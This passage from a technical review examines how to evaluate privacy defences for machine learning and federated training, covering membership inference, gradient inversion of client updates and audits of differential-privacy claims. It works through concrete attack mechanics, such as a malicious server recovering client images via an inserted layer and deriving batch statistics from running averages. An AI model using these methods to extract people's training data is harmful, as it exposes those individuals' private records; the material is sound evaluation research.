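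| Defence | TPR at 0.1% FPR, LiRA on ordinary images | TPR at 0.1% FPR, adapted test on canaries |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation from synthetic data | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| Self-supervised learning (MoCo) | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| HAMP | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| Self-supervised learning (SimCLR) | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| SELENA | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| None | 13.4% | 100% |

HAMP trains the model to be less confident and, when someone queries the finished model, replaces its confidence values with random ones in the same order. LiRA relies on those values, so it reached only 2.1%. HAMP doesn't change the predicted label, so Aerni and colleagues used a label-only attack. They queried the model on 18 shifted or mirrored copies of each image and recorded which ones it classified correctly. A simple classifier, fitted on the shadow models, turned the 18 results into a membership score. This attack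 found nearly three times as many members as LiRA on ordinary images and reached 28.5% on mislabelled canaries.

SELENA trains 25 models on overlapping parts of the data, then trains a final model on their predictions. For each image, it uses only predictions from models that did not train on that image. These predictions provably reveal nothing about an image to someone who queries only that image, but the proof does not cover similar images. If a mislabelled photo has a near-duplicate in the data, some of the models that label the near-duplicate have trained on the mislabelled photo, and they pass its wrong label on to the final model. Mislabelled canaries alone gave a TPR of 13.8%, and adding near-duplicates raised it to 52.7%. The second figure was limited because each near-duplicate was in the training data only half the time. When Aerni and colleagues always included the near-duplicates,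 the TPR was 99.7%, though they note that this resembles an attacker planting data.

In self-supervised learning, most of the training uses no labels. An encoder learns to give altered copies of the same image similar representations, and a simple classifier is then fitted on top. Wrong labels barely affect such a model, so mislabelled canaries are useless against it. Aerni and colleagues instead used pictures from a different dataset, ImageNet, as canaries. They compared the encoder's representations of two altered copies of an image, which tend to be more similar if the encoder trained on that image. The TPR was 40.6% for SimCLR and 65.0% for MoCo.

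For the other two defences, unmodified LiRA was enough to reveal membership once it targeted mislabelled images. RelaxLoss raises the training loss whenever it falls below a threshold, so that the model doesn't fit its data too closely. Distillation from synthetic data trains a second model only on artificial images labelled by the first. The second model leaked the membership of mislabelled canaries at 72.2%, although some earlier papers had argued that this method was private because the artificial images looked different from the real ones. Aerni and colleagues left the reason for the leak to future work.

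The ranking changed completely. Distillation from synthetic data went from the most private defence to the second least private, and SELENA rose from last to third. DP-SGD with too little noise for a meaningful privacy guarantee leaked less than any of them at similar accuracy.

However, the second column of results mixes two kinds of attacker. The self-supervised figures are for an attacker who has the encoder itself, whereas the HAMP figure is for one who can only query the model. The first kind fits federated learning, since every client receives the weights. An attacker with HAMP's weights can skip the step that randomises the confidence values. When Aerni and colleagues ran LiRA without that step, it was more than twice as successful on canaries as their label-only attack, with a TPR above 57%. If every attacker had the same access, HAMP would fall from first place to behind SimCLR and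 SELENA.

Researchers have little incentive to look for such problems in their own defences. Ted points out in *Paper highlight*, a blog post on the study, that a better attack takes more work and can only make a new defence harder to publish. An evaluator who compares several defences is better placed to find these problems, provided they spend similar effort adapting the attack to each.

### Do canaries exaggerate the risk?

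Few people's records resemble a mislabelled photo, so canaries may overstate the risk to ordinary people. Aerni and colleagues say they are measuring the risk to the most exposed person in a natural dataset, not the average person. Their canaries for undefended training imitate real images, since the 99.9% result came from an original CIFAR-10 image. They also searched CIFAR-10 for near-duplicates with different labels, which SELENA fails to protect, and found several. They don't use records or datasets built by an adversary, because people usually choose an empirical defence on the grounds that such cases are unrealistic.

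Another worry is that the attacker knows too much, because every shadow model's training set includes the same 49,500 images. Aerni and colleagues compared this setup with versions that drew those images afresh for each model, and found that theirs gave the same or slightly lower attack success.

The reply is convincing for undefended training, because they compared the canaries with the individual exposure of real records. They did not make that comparison for the five defences, and it would have taken thousands of models for each one. ImageNet pictures in a CIFAR-10 training set are also further from natural data than a few wrong labels. So the 65% for MoCo estimates the exposure of a very unusual record, and CIFAR-10 may not contain one that unusual. An evaluator should report results for both ordinary records and canaries, and say how the canaries were made.

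### What changes in federated training

Aerni and colleagues gave their attackers only the finished model, whereas attackers in federated training may see many rounds and even individual updates. Some federated evaluations still test only the weakest attacker. *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* (2026) uses an attacker who can only query the global model and doesn't know how the data were divided among clients. This reasonably tests what outsiders can learn from a published model, but it doesn't measure what the server could learn.

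LiRA is also harder to carry out, because every shadow model needs a complete federated run. *Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks for Privacy Measurement in Federated Learning* (2026) applies LiRA to models for aerial photographs. The paper splits the data at random into members and non-members 32 times, trains a model for each split and attacks each model with the other 31 as shadow models. With 20 clients, 10 rounds and 4 passes over the local data per round, the 32 runs take 32 × 20 × 10 × 4 = 25,600 local passes for each training method.

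The evaluator can do this because they hold all the data. A real server would need data similar to every client's and would have to guess how the data was divided among the clients. If it guessed wrong, the fitted curves would describe a different federation and the attack would probably be weaker. Other attacks require some of the victim's own records. The survey *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024) describes such records as difficult to obtain in fields like medicine.

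### FedMIA: using the other clients in place of shadow models

In *FedMIA*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) use the other clients' updates instead of shadow models. They assume that no two clients hold the same record, so if the target client has the record being tested, the other clients' updates show what training without it looks like.

In each round, the server measures how closely each client's update aligns with the record's gradient (their cosine similarity). It fits a normal distribution to the similarities of all clients except the target and calculates the fraction of that distribution below the target's similarity. If the others have a mean similarity of 0.010 and a standard deviation of 0.005, and the target has 0.018, the result is Φ(1.6) ≈ 0.95. The server averages these results over all rounds. For a non-member, the average should be around 0.5. If the rounds were independent,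 the average over 300 rounds would have a standard deviation of only about 0.017, so even 0.6 would be strong evidence of membership.

Zhu and colleagues also have the server discard any other client whose value is more than three standard deviations above the mean, in case that client holds the record. This never happens with their usual ten clients, because one of nine values can be at most √8 ≈ 2.8 standard deviations from their mean. The step can have an effect only with twelve or more clients.

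They tested the attack with ten clients and 300 rounds. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, and a network called ResNet18, FedMIA reached a TPR of 68.7% at 0.1% FPR, while a simple loss threshold reached 0.36%. The table below gives results for DermNet, a dataset of skin disease photographs, and a different network, AlexNet:

| Attack | AUC | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 0.68 | 0.3% |
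| Loss followed over the rounds | 0.94 | 22.8% |
| Cosine similarity averaged over the rounds | 0.85 | 41% |
| FedMIA with cosine similarity | 0.87 | 62.3% |

Of these attacks, the one that follows the loss has the highest AUC, but FedMIA identifies nearly three times as many members at a low false-positive rate. Zhu and colleagues say that secure aggregation blocks FedMIA because the server no longer has individual updates. FedMIA therefore belongs in tests of defences that leave those updates visible to the server, such as central DP.

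Heterogeneity makes the attack much stronger. When Zhu and colleagues divided the CIFAR-100 classes very unevenly among the clients, the TPR rose from 68.7% to 98.9%. Some of this increase may not come from memorisation. They point out that if a client holds only a few classes, the label alone rules out most non-members. An evaluator should therefore draw non-members with the same mix of labels as the victim's data.

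The evaluator also needs two groups of non-members. Bai and colleagues distinguish records that belong to other clients from records that nobody in the federation holds. When only some clients used a defence, the defended clients' records became harder to tell from outside records but easier to tell from other clients' records. A test that uses only outside records would miss the second effect.

Uneven data also expose some clients more than others. *FinP* (Zhao, Srewa and Elmalaki, 2026) gives the example of wearable devices that learn to recognise activities. People with disabilities or chronic illnesses may move in unusual ways, which makes the model more likely to memorise their data. An average over all clients hides this, so the evaluator should also report the result for the most exposed client.

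Canaries would help here too, but they need to be spread across clients. If a client has 5,000 images, 500 mislabelled ones would make up a tenth of its data and change its training. Planting 50 with each of ten such clients keeps the share at 1%, the same as in the centralised tests. FedMIA needs no shadow models, but one run isn't enough to measure an FPR of 0.1%. If half of the 500 canaries are in the training data, only 250 non-members remain.

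### One strong attack is not enough

Bai and colleagues ran seven attacks, all of which use information from many rounds, against several defences. Their setup had ten clients, 100 rounds, CIFAR-100 and ResNet18. These are the results for FedMIA and for SeqMIA, an attack on the clients' local models, when all ten clients used the defence:

| Defence | FedMIA, TPR at 0.1% FPR | SeqMIA, TPR at 0.1% FPR | Change in accuracy |
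|---|---|---|---|
| None (46% accuracy) | 12.4% | 10.6% | – |
| HAMP | 3.4% | 59.7% | −14 points |
| DP-SGD | 1.4% | 46.8% | −16 points |
| Mixup, which trains on blends of images | 7.4% | 25.5% | −21 points |
| CoFedMID, the new defence | 0.5% | 0.6% | −4 points |

An evaluator should test each defence with several attacks and rank defences by the strongest result, not the average, because an attacker can pick whichever attack works best. Measured by FedMIA alone, HAMP removes almost three quarters of the leakage, but SeqMIA found more than five times as many members with HAMP as without any defence. In the test where two clients defended themselves, Bai and colleagues report an average TPR of about 4% for DP-SGD over the seven attacks, but the strongest attack reached 15.6%.

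The 12.4% that Bai and colleagues measured for FedMIA against undefended training is also far below the 68.7% that Zhu and colleagues measured on the same dataset and network. Bai and colleagues used a third as many rounds and only one pass over the local data per round. Zhu and colleagues had found that more rounds (up to about 200) and more local passes strengthen the attack. A paper that tested its defence with Bai and colleagues' settings but copied the undefended baseline from Zhu and colleagues would report a large improvement even if the defence did nothing. The evaluator has to rerun the undefended model with the same settings as the defended one.

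CoFedMID is a defence for a group of cooperating clients. Each client trains on only some of the classes in each round and adds noise that cancels out when the server averages the group's updates. Bai and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack on the group's average, where the noise is gone. With half the clients in the group, FedMIA's TPR rose from 0.5% to 5.4%, compared with 1.5% for the same attack on undefended training. CoFedMID therefore made things worse by TPR, but it still helped by AUC, which was 0.55 compared with 0.68 undefended. Bai and colleagues conclude that the defence is robust. The TPRs are small, but that conclusion depends on which measure is used.

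Stronger adaptations seem possible. The final layer of a client's update often shows which classes it trained on, just as it revealed typed words in the Gboard experiments, so an attacker could average FedMIA's results over only the rounds in which the client used the record's class. According to the paper, each client also adds noise to the last part of the model, using the same random number for every weight. An attacker might estimate this number from the average shift of those weights and subtract it. Until someone has tried both, the 0.5% is only a lower limit on what CoFedMID leaks.

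### Averages in recent work

Many federated learning papers still report average attack accuracy. The review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) reports that distillation-based defences typically reduce the accuracy of membership attacks to about 50–55%. Attack A had an accuracy of 55% when it exposed 100 of 1,000 members with certainty.

*Find a Scapegoat* (2025) studies malicious clients who send poisoned updates to make members easier to recognise. On Texas100, a dataset of hospital records, its attack was 89.7% accurate against plain averaging and 80.3% accurate against the most effective of the aggregation rules it tested. An attack with 80.3% accuracy could identify 2 × 0.803 − 1 ≈ 61% of members without mistaking any non-member for a member, or it could be wrong about a fifth of members and a fifth of non-members. These two cases are very different for the patients but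 have the same accuracy.

The evaluation of FedLP, a defence against a different attack, has a similar problem. *Quantifying and Defending against the Privacy Risk in Logit-based Federated Learning*, by Wan, Gao and colleagues, studies systems in which clients share their models' outputs on public data instead of weights. The server can train a copy of a client's model from these outputs, and FedLP alters the outputs to make the copy worse. The paper defines the privacy risk as the copy's average accuracy on the client's private data. A copy with low average accuracy could still reproduce the original model's answers on the few records that the original memorised most strongly. An evaluator could test for this by planting mislabelled canaries in the client's data and running a membership attack on the copy.

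## Testing whether training data can be rebuilt from updates

Gradient inversion, which tries to rebuild records from a client's update, fails in many settings where membership inference works. In those settings, every defence will appear to stop gradient inversion, even one that has no effect.

Overestimating the attack also has drawbacks. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, by Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, describes a Swedish pilot project in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The Swedish privacy authority concluded that the local model weights might expose patient data through gradient inversion, and the project ended without an extension. The project used tables of patient data, whereas the most convincing demonstrations of the attack are on images.

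### How an update reveals an image

Suppose a neuron in a model's first layer computes w·x + b from an input x, and e is the rate at which the loss changes with the neuron's output. The gradient is e·x for the weights and e for the bias, so dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives x. If the input is (0.2, 0.9) and e is 0.5, the client sends (0.1, 0.45) and 0.5, and the server's operator recovers the input exactly.

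A second record in the batch spoils this. If it is (0.8, 0.1) with e = 0.3, the gradients add up to (0.34, 0.48) and 0.8, and the division gives (0.425, 0.6), a blend of the two records. Most image models also begin with a different kind of layer, for which the division doesn't work. Attackers therefore usually search for an image x whose gradient points in the same direction as the observed gradient g:

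minimise 1 − ⟨∇ℓ(x), g⟩ / (‖∇ℓ(x)‖ · ‖g‖) + λ · TV(x)

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two gradients. TV (total variation) sums the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it steers the search away from random speckle. Some attackers also restrict the search to images that a pre-trained generator can produce.

### Scoring a reconstruction

Three measures compare a rebuilt image with the original. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is 10 · log₁₀(1/MSE) for pixel values between 0 and 1, where MSE is the mean squared error. A higher PSNR means more leakage. If a picture's pixels have a standard deviation of 0.25, a flat image in its average colour gets 12 decibels, so a PSNR of 12 may mean that the attacker recovered nothing. SSIM, the structural similarity, compares brightness, contrast and structure in small patches, and is 1 for identical images. LPIPS measures how differently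 a pre-trained neural network responds to the two images. It is 0 for identical images, so a lower value means more leakage.

Papers differ in which of these measures they use. *FEDLAD* (2024), a benchmark for such attacks, lists four well-known ones. One was originally scored with MSE alone, and only one was scored with all of MSE, PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS.

Even scores on the same measure may not be comparable across papers. Du, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning*, treat an image with an LPIPS above 0.1 as unrecognisable. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, measured an average of 0.45 for undefended batches of 16 images and described the reconstructions as visually similar to the originals. Both used CIFAR-10, so their LPIPS scales probably differ, perhaps because their software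 computes LPIPS with different networks. An evaluator should compute all scores with the same code and look at the images before setting a threshold.

SSIM has a similar problem. Valadi and colleagues got 0.054 for small images they could recognise and 0.343 for a large one in which they could see only traces of colour.

An average over images can also hide a clear reconstruction, just as it hides exposed members in membership tests. If 49 images score an LPIPS of 0.60 and one scores 0.02, the average is 0.59. Du and colleagues defend averages on the grounds that images in one batch usually come out about equally well. However, they also counted an image as leaked if its PSNR was above 18 and its LPIPS below 0.1, with these results for a direct search on CIFAR-10:

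| Images in the batch | Average LPIPS | Share of images leaked | Chance that the most exposed image leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.034 | 67% | 95% |
| 15 | 0.079 | 15% | 84% |
| 20 | 0.093 | 4% | 48% |
| 50 | 0.117 | 0% | 0% |

With 20 images, only 4% of the images leaked, but the most exposed one leaked about half the time. With a generator and batches of 100, the most exposed image still leaked in about 9% of cases, even though the average of 0.132 looks safe. The evaluator should therefore report the best reconstruction and the number of leaked images next to the average.

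None of these measures shows whether the private part of an image was recovered. When Du and colleagues tried to rebuild photographs of clocks, they recovered the outlines but not the time. For a photo of a letter or a number plate, the evaluator should check whether anyone can read the text.

### The settings that decide the outcome

| Setting | Easier to rebuild | Harder to rebuild |
|---|---|---|
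| Images per batch | one | dozens |
| Image size | 32×32 pixels | 224×224 pixels |
| Local steps before the upload | one | many |
| Stage of training | first rounds | later rounds |
| Labels | known and all different | unknown or repeated |
| Batch-normalisation statistics | known or fixed | unknown |
| Server | alters the model | follows the protocol |

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, tested attacks on 64 images from each of four datasets. They derived an error bound that grows with the square root of the number of pixel values in the batch. The bound rises by a factor of 1.4 when the batch size doubles, and by a factor of 2 when the height and width of the images both double. The proof assumes a bowl-shaped objective, which deep networks don't have, so this is only a rule of thumb, but attacks also did worse on larger images and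 batches in experiments. Du and colleagues found that attacks worked well on images smaller than 64×64 pixels in batches of fewer than 30. Valadi and colleagues partly rebuilt a single 224×224 image from the gradient of Swin-T, a modern image model, but got little more than noise from a batch of two.

A failed attack doesn't prove that the information is missing from the update. The gradient of ResNet-18, the network in most of these tests, has about 11 million entries, as many as there are pixel values in 3,600 CIFAR images or 74 images of 224×224 pixels. Current attacks fail with far fewer images than that, so better ones might succeed with more.

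Local steps make the client's data harder to rebuild because the server receives only the total change in the weights. On four CIFAR-10 images, Du and colleagues measured an LPIPS distance between the originals and the reconstructions of 0.019 after one step, 0.123 after two and 0.252 after eight. Their attacker treated the total change as a single gradient. A better attacker simulates the client's steps. With five passes over the local data in batches of 16 CIFAR-100 images, Guo and colleagues measured an LPIPS of 0.328 without simulation, 0.170 when they simulated the steps with the wrong settings and 0.114 with the right ones.

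In the usual protocol the server sends the clients their training program, so its operator would often know the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes, although Du and colleagues consider this unrealistic. The gain from knowing these settings varies. In a test with ten mini-batches, Du and colleagues got an LPIPS of 0.143 with the knowledge and 0.145 without it.

Testing only the finished model would make any defence look good, because a trained model produces similar gradients for different images. Du and colleagues attacked nine networks throughout 100 rounds of training and found high risk only in the early rounds. For VGG-11, the PSNR of the rebuilt images stayed below 10 after about round 15. A hospital that takes part in every round is always present for the first 15, while a phone that joins one random round out of 1,000 has a 1.5% chance of joining during them.

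### Labels, batch statistics and the server's role

Huang and colleagues showed in 2021 that the leading attack of the time relied on two hidden assumptions, one of which was that the attacker knew the labels. An attacker can often work out the labels from the last layer's gradient if every image in the batch has a different one, but cannot tell how many images share a label. Repeated labels also make the images harder to reconstruct. In batches of four, Guo and colleagues gave the attacker the labels and measured a PSNR of 22.0 when all the labels differed and 14.0 when all four were the same. A test on batches without repeated labels therefore favours the attacker, and clients that hold only a few classes may be safer than such a test suggests.

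The other assumption was that the attacker knows the exact mean and variance of the current batch, which batch normalisation uses to rescale the values inside a network. The code for the attack supplied these statistics. When Huang and colleagues withheld them, the reconstructions of 16 small images lost some detail, and the reconstruction of a large image was no longer recognisable. The researchers advised clients to use batch normalisation but keep the batch's statistics private.

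Clients that don't share their batch statistics may still reveal them through a running average, which many systems do share. The new running average is usually 90% the old average and 10% the new batch's mean. Valadi and colleagues point out that the server knows the old average because it sent it to the client. If the server sent 0.50 and gets back 0.53, the batch's mean was 10 × 0.53 − 9 × 0.50 = 0.80. The calculation is exact only if the client takes a single training step. A defence that hides the batch statistics but shares the running average needs testing against this attack.

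The evaluator also has to train the way real clients do. Valadi and colleagues couldn't rebuild images from a standard ResNet-18 when it normalised with statistics from the current batch, but they could when the client used fixed statistics, as models normally do after training. Whether the attack worked also depended on the order of operations inside the network. So the evaluator has to keep both normalisation and architecture the same across comparisons.

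These results assume a server operator who follows the protocol. A malicious operator can insert a layer at the front of the model in which each neuron responds only to images brighter than its own threshold. Subtracting the gradients of two neighbouring neurons leaves only the contribution of images whose brightness lies between their thresholds. If there is only one such image, the division from the first example recovers it exactly. With 1,000 of these neurons, Guo and colleagues recovered at least 60 of 64 images at every batch size from 1 to 64. Large batches don't prevent this attack, but clients can notice the extra layer. *Hear No Evil* proposes checking the model's parameters before training, which should also catch subtler changes. Results for defences tested against passive servers can't be fairly compared with results for defences tested against malicious ones.

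### How much realistic settings protect

Du et al., Guo et al. and Valadi et al. all conclude that a passive server poses a limited threat to realistic image systems. Their agreement is good evidence for systems with large images, many local steps and modern networks. But Valadi et al. used only one target image per setting and excluded generators trained on similar data. They also warn that common medical-imaging systems, which have small networks and low resolution, resemble the ones they found vulnerable.

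New attacks also keep appearing. In *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) target realistic federated settings. In *Cracking Federated Privacy*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) aim to make the attack less dependent on its starting guess.

### Defences that passed a weak test

Gradient pruning, in which the client sets the smallest entries of its gradient to zero before sending it, is the clearest case of a defence that failed against a stronger attack. The 2019 paper that introduced gradient inversion reported that pruning more than 70% of the entries made images unrecognisable. Huang and colleagues repeated the test with a stronger attack on 50 CIFAR-10 images and ResNet-18, and could still recognise images at 90% pruning. Stopping the attack took about 99.9%, which lowered test accuracy from 93.4% to 83.6%. With single-image batches, pruning at the recommended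 70% barely reduced the quality of the reconstructions. Their average LPIPS, which is lower when an image is closer to the original, was 0.22, compared with 0.19 without a defence.

A fixed attack also handles pruning badly. Suppose the true gradient is (4, 0.5, −3, 0.4) and the client sends (4, 0, −3, 0). The true image produces the full gradient, which has a cosine similarity of 0.992 with the pruned one, so some wrong image may match better. An attacker who knows about the pruning compares only the nonzero entries, where the true image matches perfectly.

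Earlier tests had found gradient compression to be a very effective defence that kept accuracy high. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning To Invert*, adapted the whole attack to the defence. They computed gradients on data similar to the client's, applied the client's defence to those gradients, and trained a network to recover the original data from the defended gradients. This simple attack broke existing defences for both image and text models. It needs similar data, though, and Guo and colleagues found that the method weakens as batches and images get larger.

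Dropout and random noise also need to be tested against adapted attacks. Dropout switches off random neurons during training, so an attacker who computes gradients with a different set of neurons switched off can't match the client's gradients. Valadi and colleagues cite work showing that the attacker can infer the dropped neurons from updates computed on fewer than four images. Noise protects less if the attacker can combine updates from several rounds. If a client trains on the same image in 100 rounds with independent noise, searching for one image that fits all 100 gradients has roughly the effect of dividing the noise by ten. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists attacks that combine several rounds among recent advances, so a test on a single round is too lenient.

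Du and colleagues tested four simple defences with 100 clients, including one victim that took a single training step on ten images. They concluded that most of the defences stop the strongest attacks without much loss of accuracy. Quantisation, which rounds gradients to a few bits, did best. At two bits it reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 by at most 5%. However, they accepted accuracy losses of up to 30%. An attack designed for altered gradients also reached an LPIPS of 0.053 and 0.045 against clipping on CIFAR-100, and 0.091 against pruning with a Swin model, all below the threshold above which they counted an image as safe. Clipping's failure isn't surprising, because clipping a whole update shortens it without changing its direction, and most attacks match only the direction.

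Huang and colleagues give a good example of adapting an attack to a defence. InstaHide blends each image with others and flips the signs of random pixels, so the attack's usual preference for smooth images no longer works. They therefore applied that preference to the absolute pixel values and tuned its weight separately for each defence. In batches of 32, InstaHide combined with 90% pruning still made the reconstructed images almost unrecognisable, but lowered accuracy by about seven points.

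### An undefended control that leaks

The attack on the undefended control needs the same images, training round, number of restarts and tuning effort as the attacks on the defended models, and it has to rebuild some of the training data. Otherwise the test can't distinguish between defences. With Swin-T and a batch of two, for example, a defence that did nothing would pass.

It helps to run the test twice, once with the planned federated settings and once with the attack made as easy as possible, using one small image, one local step, an untrained model and known labels. If the undefended model leaks data only in the easy version, the protection comes from the planned settings and shouldn't be credited to a defence. The easy version still shows which defence would hold up best if attacks improved.

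An attack can also fail because its numerical precision is too low. For YOLOv8-nano, an object detector, Valadi and colleagues found that the search objective differed by only about 10⁻¹⁰ between random noise and the true image. Single-precision numbers are too coarse for such differences, so the attack returned a uniform image. In double precision, it recovered faint but visible structure when the client used fixed normalisation statistics.

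They also developed a check that needs less computation and uses the true image, which an evaluator has. It moves in a straight line from random noise to that image and tests whether each step lowers the objective more than the best of ten random steps of the same length. For YOLOv8-nano with normal training, a random step lowered it more 97% of the time, so the objective gave the search almost no guidance. With fixed statistics, random steps never did better. The check can rule out a reconstruction but can't confirm one, because two networks passed it and still resisted the attack. It also didn't work for images of 224×224 pixels.

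Attacks that use a generator need another control. Guo and colleagues replaced the client's gradient with random noise and still got plausible images of the right class, because the attacker knew the label and the generator could produce a typical image from it. Evaluators should therefore repeat every generator-based attack with random noise in place of the gradient, and count only the improvement over that result as evidence that the update leaked anything.

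## Auditing a claimed privacy guarantee

A differential privacy guarantee limits every attack, but only if the proof is correct and the program does what the proof assumes. An auditor tests this by attacking the training procedure and calculating the smallest ε consistent with the attack's success. If that number is higher than the claimed ε, the claim is false, but a lower number does not prove the claim true.

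### From an attack to a lower limit on ε

The DP inequality limits an attack's TPR to e^ε · FPR + δ. Solving for ε gives the audit formula:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Suppose an auditor trains a model 1,000 times with a certain record and 1,000 times without it. The attack flags the record in 100 of the runs that included it and in 5 of the runs that didn't. The measured true positive rate (TPR) is therefore 10% and the false positive rate (FPR) is 0.5%, which gives an estimate for ε of ln(0.1/0.005) ≈ 3.0. But the number of false alarms could be low by chance, so the auditor has to use the lowest TPR and the highest FPR that are plausible given the counts. These usually come from Clopper-Pearson intervals, which are exact for counts. At 95% confidence for each rate, the TPR could be as low as 8.5% and the FPR as high as 1.05%, so the audit shows only that ε ≥ 2.1.

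The number of runs limits the ε an audit can show, even with a perfect attack. If the attack makes no false accusation in 1,000 runs without the record, the true FPR p could still be as high as about 0.3%, the solution of (1 − p)^1000 = 0.05. By the same calculation, the TPR is at least 99.7%. An audit of this size therefore can't show more than ε ≈ ln(0.997/0.003) ≈ 5.8, even for a program that publishes the record. To show a given ε, an audit needs about 3e^ε runs without the record, which is about 9,000 for ε = 8 and 66,000 for ε = 10.

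Small counts make an audited ε less reliable. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* that 11 correct accusations and one false one give an uncorrected ε of 2.4, which the confidence intervals reduce to zero. A low audited ε therefore doesn't prove privacy, because the attack may have been weak or the auditor may have trained too few models to detect a leak.

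### Statistical shortcuts

The auditor also has to choose the attack's threshold. If the auditor tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the highest ε, that ε may be high by chance, so it needs to be measured again at that threshold on fresh models. Modi and colleagues point out that many recent audits skip this step. Another common shortcut is to assume that the privacy of the training run follows a Gaussian trade-off curve, so that one measured point determines the whole curve. Modi and colleagues prove that this assumption can fail with Poisson sampling or when the attacker sees only the final model.

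They report several versions of an audit of DP-SGD, trained in one place on the handwritten digits of MNIST with a proved ε of 10. All of them use the same 400 models:

| How the auditor calculated the limit | Audited ε |
|---|---|
| Same models for choosing and measuring, Gaussian curve | 3.71 |
| Half the models for choosing, half for measuring, Gaussian curve | 1.58 |
| Same models for choosing and measuring, no assumed curve | 1.07 |
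| Half the models for choosing, half for measuring, no assumed curve | 0.18 |

Only the last row gives a valid lower limit. A paper that audited its own defence with the last method and the baseline with the first would report a twentyfold improvement even if the two defences were identical.

### Many canaries in one run

Training a federated model even once can take weeks. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) uses many canaries in one run instead of many runs. The auditor flips a coin for each canary to decide whether it joins the training data, trains once, and then guesses the coin flips, with the option to skip canaries that are hard to guess. If training is ε-DP with a negligible δ, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1), which is 73% at ε = 1 and 98.2% at ε = 4. An auditor who gets 900 of 1,000 guesses right has shown that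 ε is at least about 2.0, after allowing for chance.

They audited a model trained with DP-SGD on CIFAR-10, again in one place, with 5,000 canaries among 50,000 images. The attacker could insert arbitrary gradients and saw the model after every step. For proved ε values of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the audit gave lower bounds of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. At ε = 8, the canaries lowered accuracy from 78% to 76%. The audit was much weaker when the attacker could only add images and see the final model, and it became even weaker when the training set contained many ordinary images.

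Part of the gap between the audited and claimed ε comes from the audit method. Steinke and colleagues simulated 100,000 canaries with Gaussian noise whose exact ε is 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵, and their best lower bound was 2.7. Their proof has to cover algorithms that leak many records at once in rare runs, which multiplies the effect of δ by more than a thousand. An evaluator who reads 2.7 as the true ε would underestimate how much a correctly implemented mechanism leaks.

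One-run audits still require adding canaries before training. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) audits models that are already trained, using fixed sets of members and non-members. The paper compares this to an observational study rather than a randomised trial. The two sets may differ for reasons unrelated to training, so the method must correct for those differences.

### An audit built for federated learning

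Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues (2023) use canary clients instead of canary records in *One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning*. Each canary client picks one random direction and, whenever it takes part, sends an update in that direction at the maximum length that clipping allows. After training, the auditor measures the cosine similarity between each canary's direction and the final model.

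One training run is enough, because the distribution of the cosine for a canary left out of training can be calculated. In a model with d weights, the cosine of a random direction is almost exactly normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, which is about 0.0005 for a model with 4.1 million weights. If the canaries included in training have an average cosine of 0.001 and the same standard deviation, the means of the two distributions are two standard deviations apart, which corresponds to μ = 2, or ε ≈ 10 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Random directions work as canaries because in so many dimensions they are nearly perpendicular to each other and to the real updates.

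The method also covers an attacker who sees every round. The auditor then records each canary's highest cosine across all rounds and compares it with the highest cosines of canaries that were never used. Andrew and colleagues tested both attackers on a next-word model for StackOverflow, with 1,000 canaries among 341,000 clients. Each real client took part only once over the 2,048 rounds.

| Proved ε | Estimate, attacker sees every round | Estimate, attacker sees the final model |
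|---|---|---|
| none (clipping only) | 45,800 | 4.60 |
| 300 | 382 | 1.97 |
| 100 | 89 | 1.18 |
| 30 | 2.7 | 0.57 |

Adding the canary clients changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points. The method doesn't depend on how the server picks clients, as long as canaries take part in the same pattern as real ones. This makes it very useful in cross-device training, where nobody knows the true sampling rate. The method wouldn't suit a group of 20 hospitals, because hundreds of canary clients would outnumber the real ones.

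Andrew and colleagues stress that these numbers are estimates, not lower limits. One estimate, 382, exceeds the proved maximum of 300, while a valid 95% lower limit from the same 1,000 canaries could never exceed 6.24. They argue that the attack must be strong because the estimates for an attacker who sees every round are close to the proved values, which makes the low estimates for the final model more believable. The estimates are close in the rows at 300 and 100, but in the row at 30 the estimate is only 2.7. The proof assumes an attacker who knows in which round the client took part, and the attacker in this test doesn't know that, so the true leak could be anywhere between the estimate and the proved value.

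In the first row, clipping without noise has no privacy guarantee, yet its estimated ε for the final model is 4.60. In a table next to a DP method with a proved ε of 8, it would misleadingly look more private.

### Audits that disproved a claim

An audit is most conclusive when its lower limit on ε exceeds the claimed ε. In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) audited the public code for backpropagation clipping, a training method that appeared to beat the state of the art by a factor of 30. They found with 99.9999999% confidence that the code did not satisfy the claimed guarantee. Using the method as a baseline at its stated ε would have made correct methods look worse than they should.

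Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, audited the practice of shuffling the data while reporting the ε for Poisson sampling. They took 101 combinations of settings from two papers on private image and language models. One of these papers says that it shuffles. For the other, they found out by reading its code. In two thirds of the settings, the measured ε was substantially higher than the claimed one. The table shows the largest gap for each dataset:

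| Dataset | Claimed ε | Measured ε |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (text) | 3.00 | 12.73 |
| Persona-Chat (text) | 2.99 | 11.08 |
| QNLI (text) | 3.00 | 10.60 |
| SST-2 (text) | 3.00 | 9.80 |
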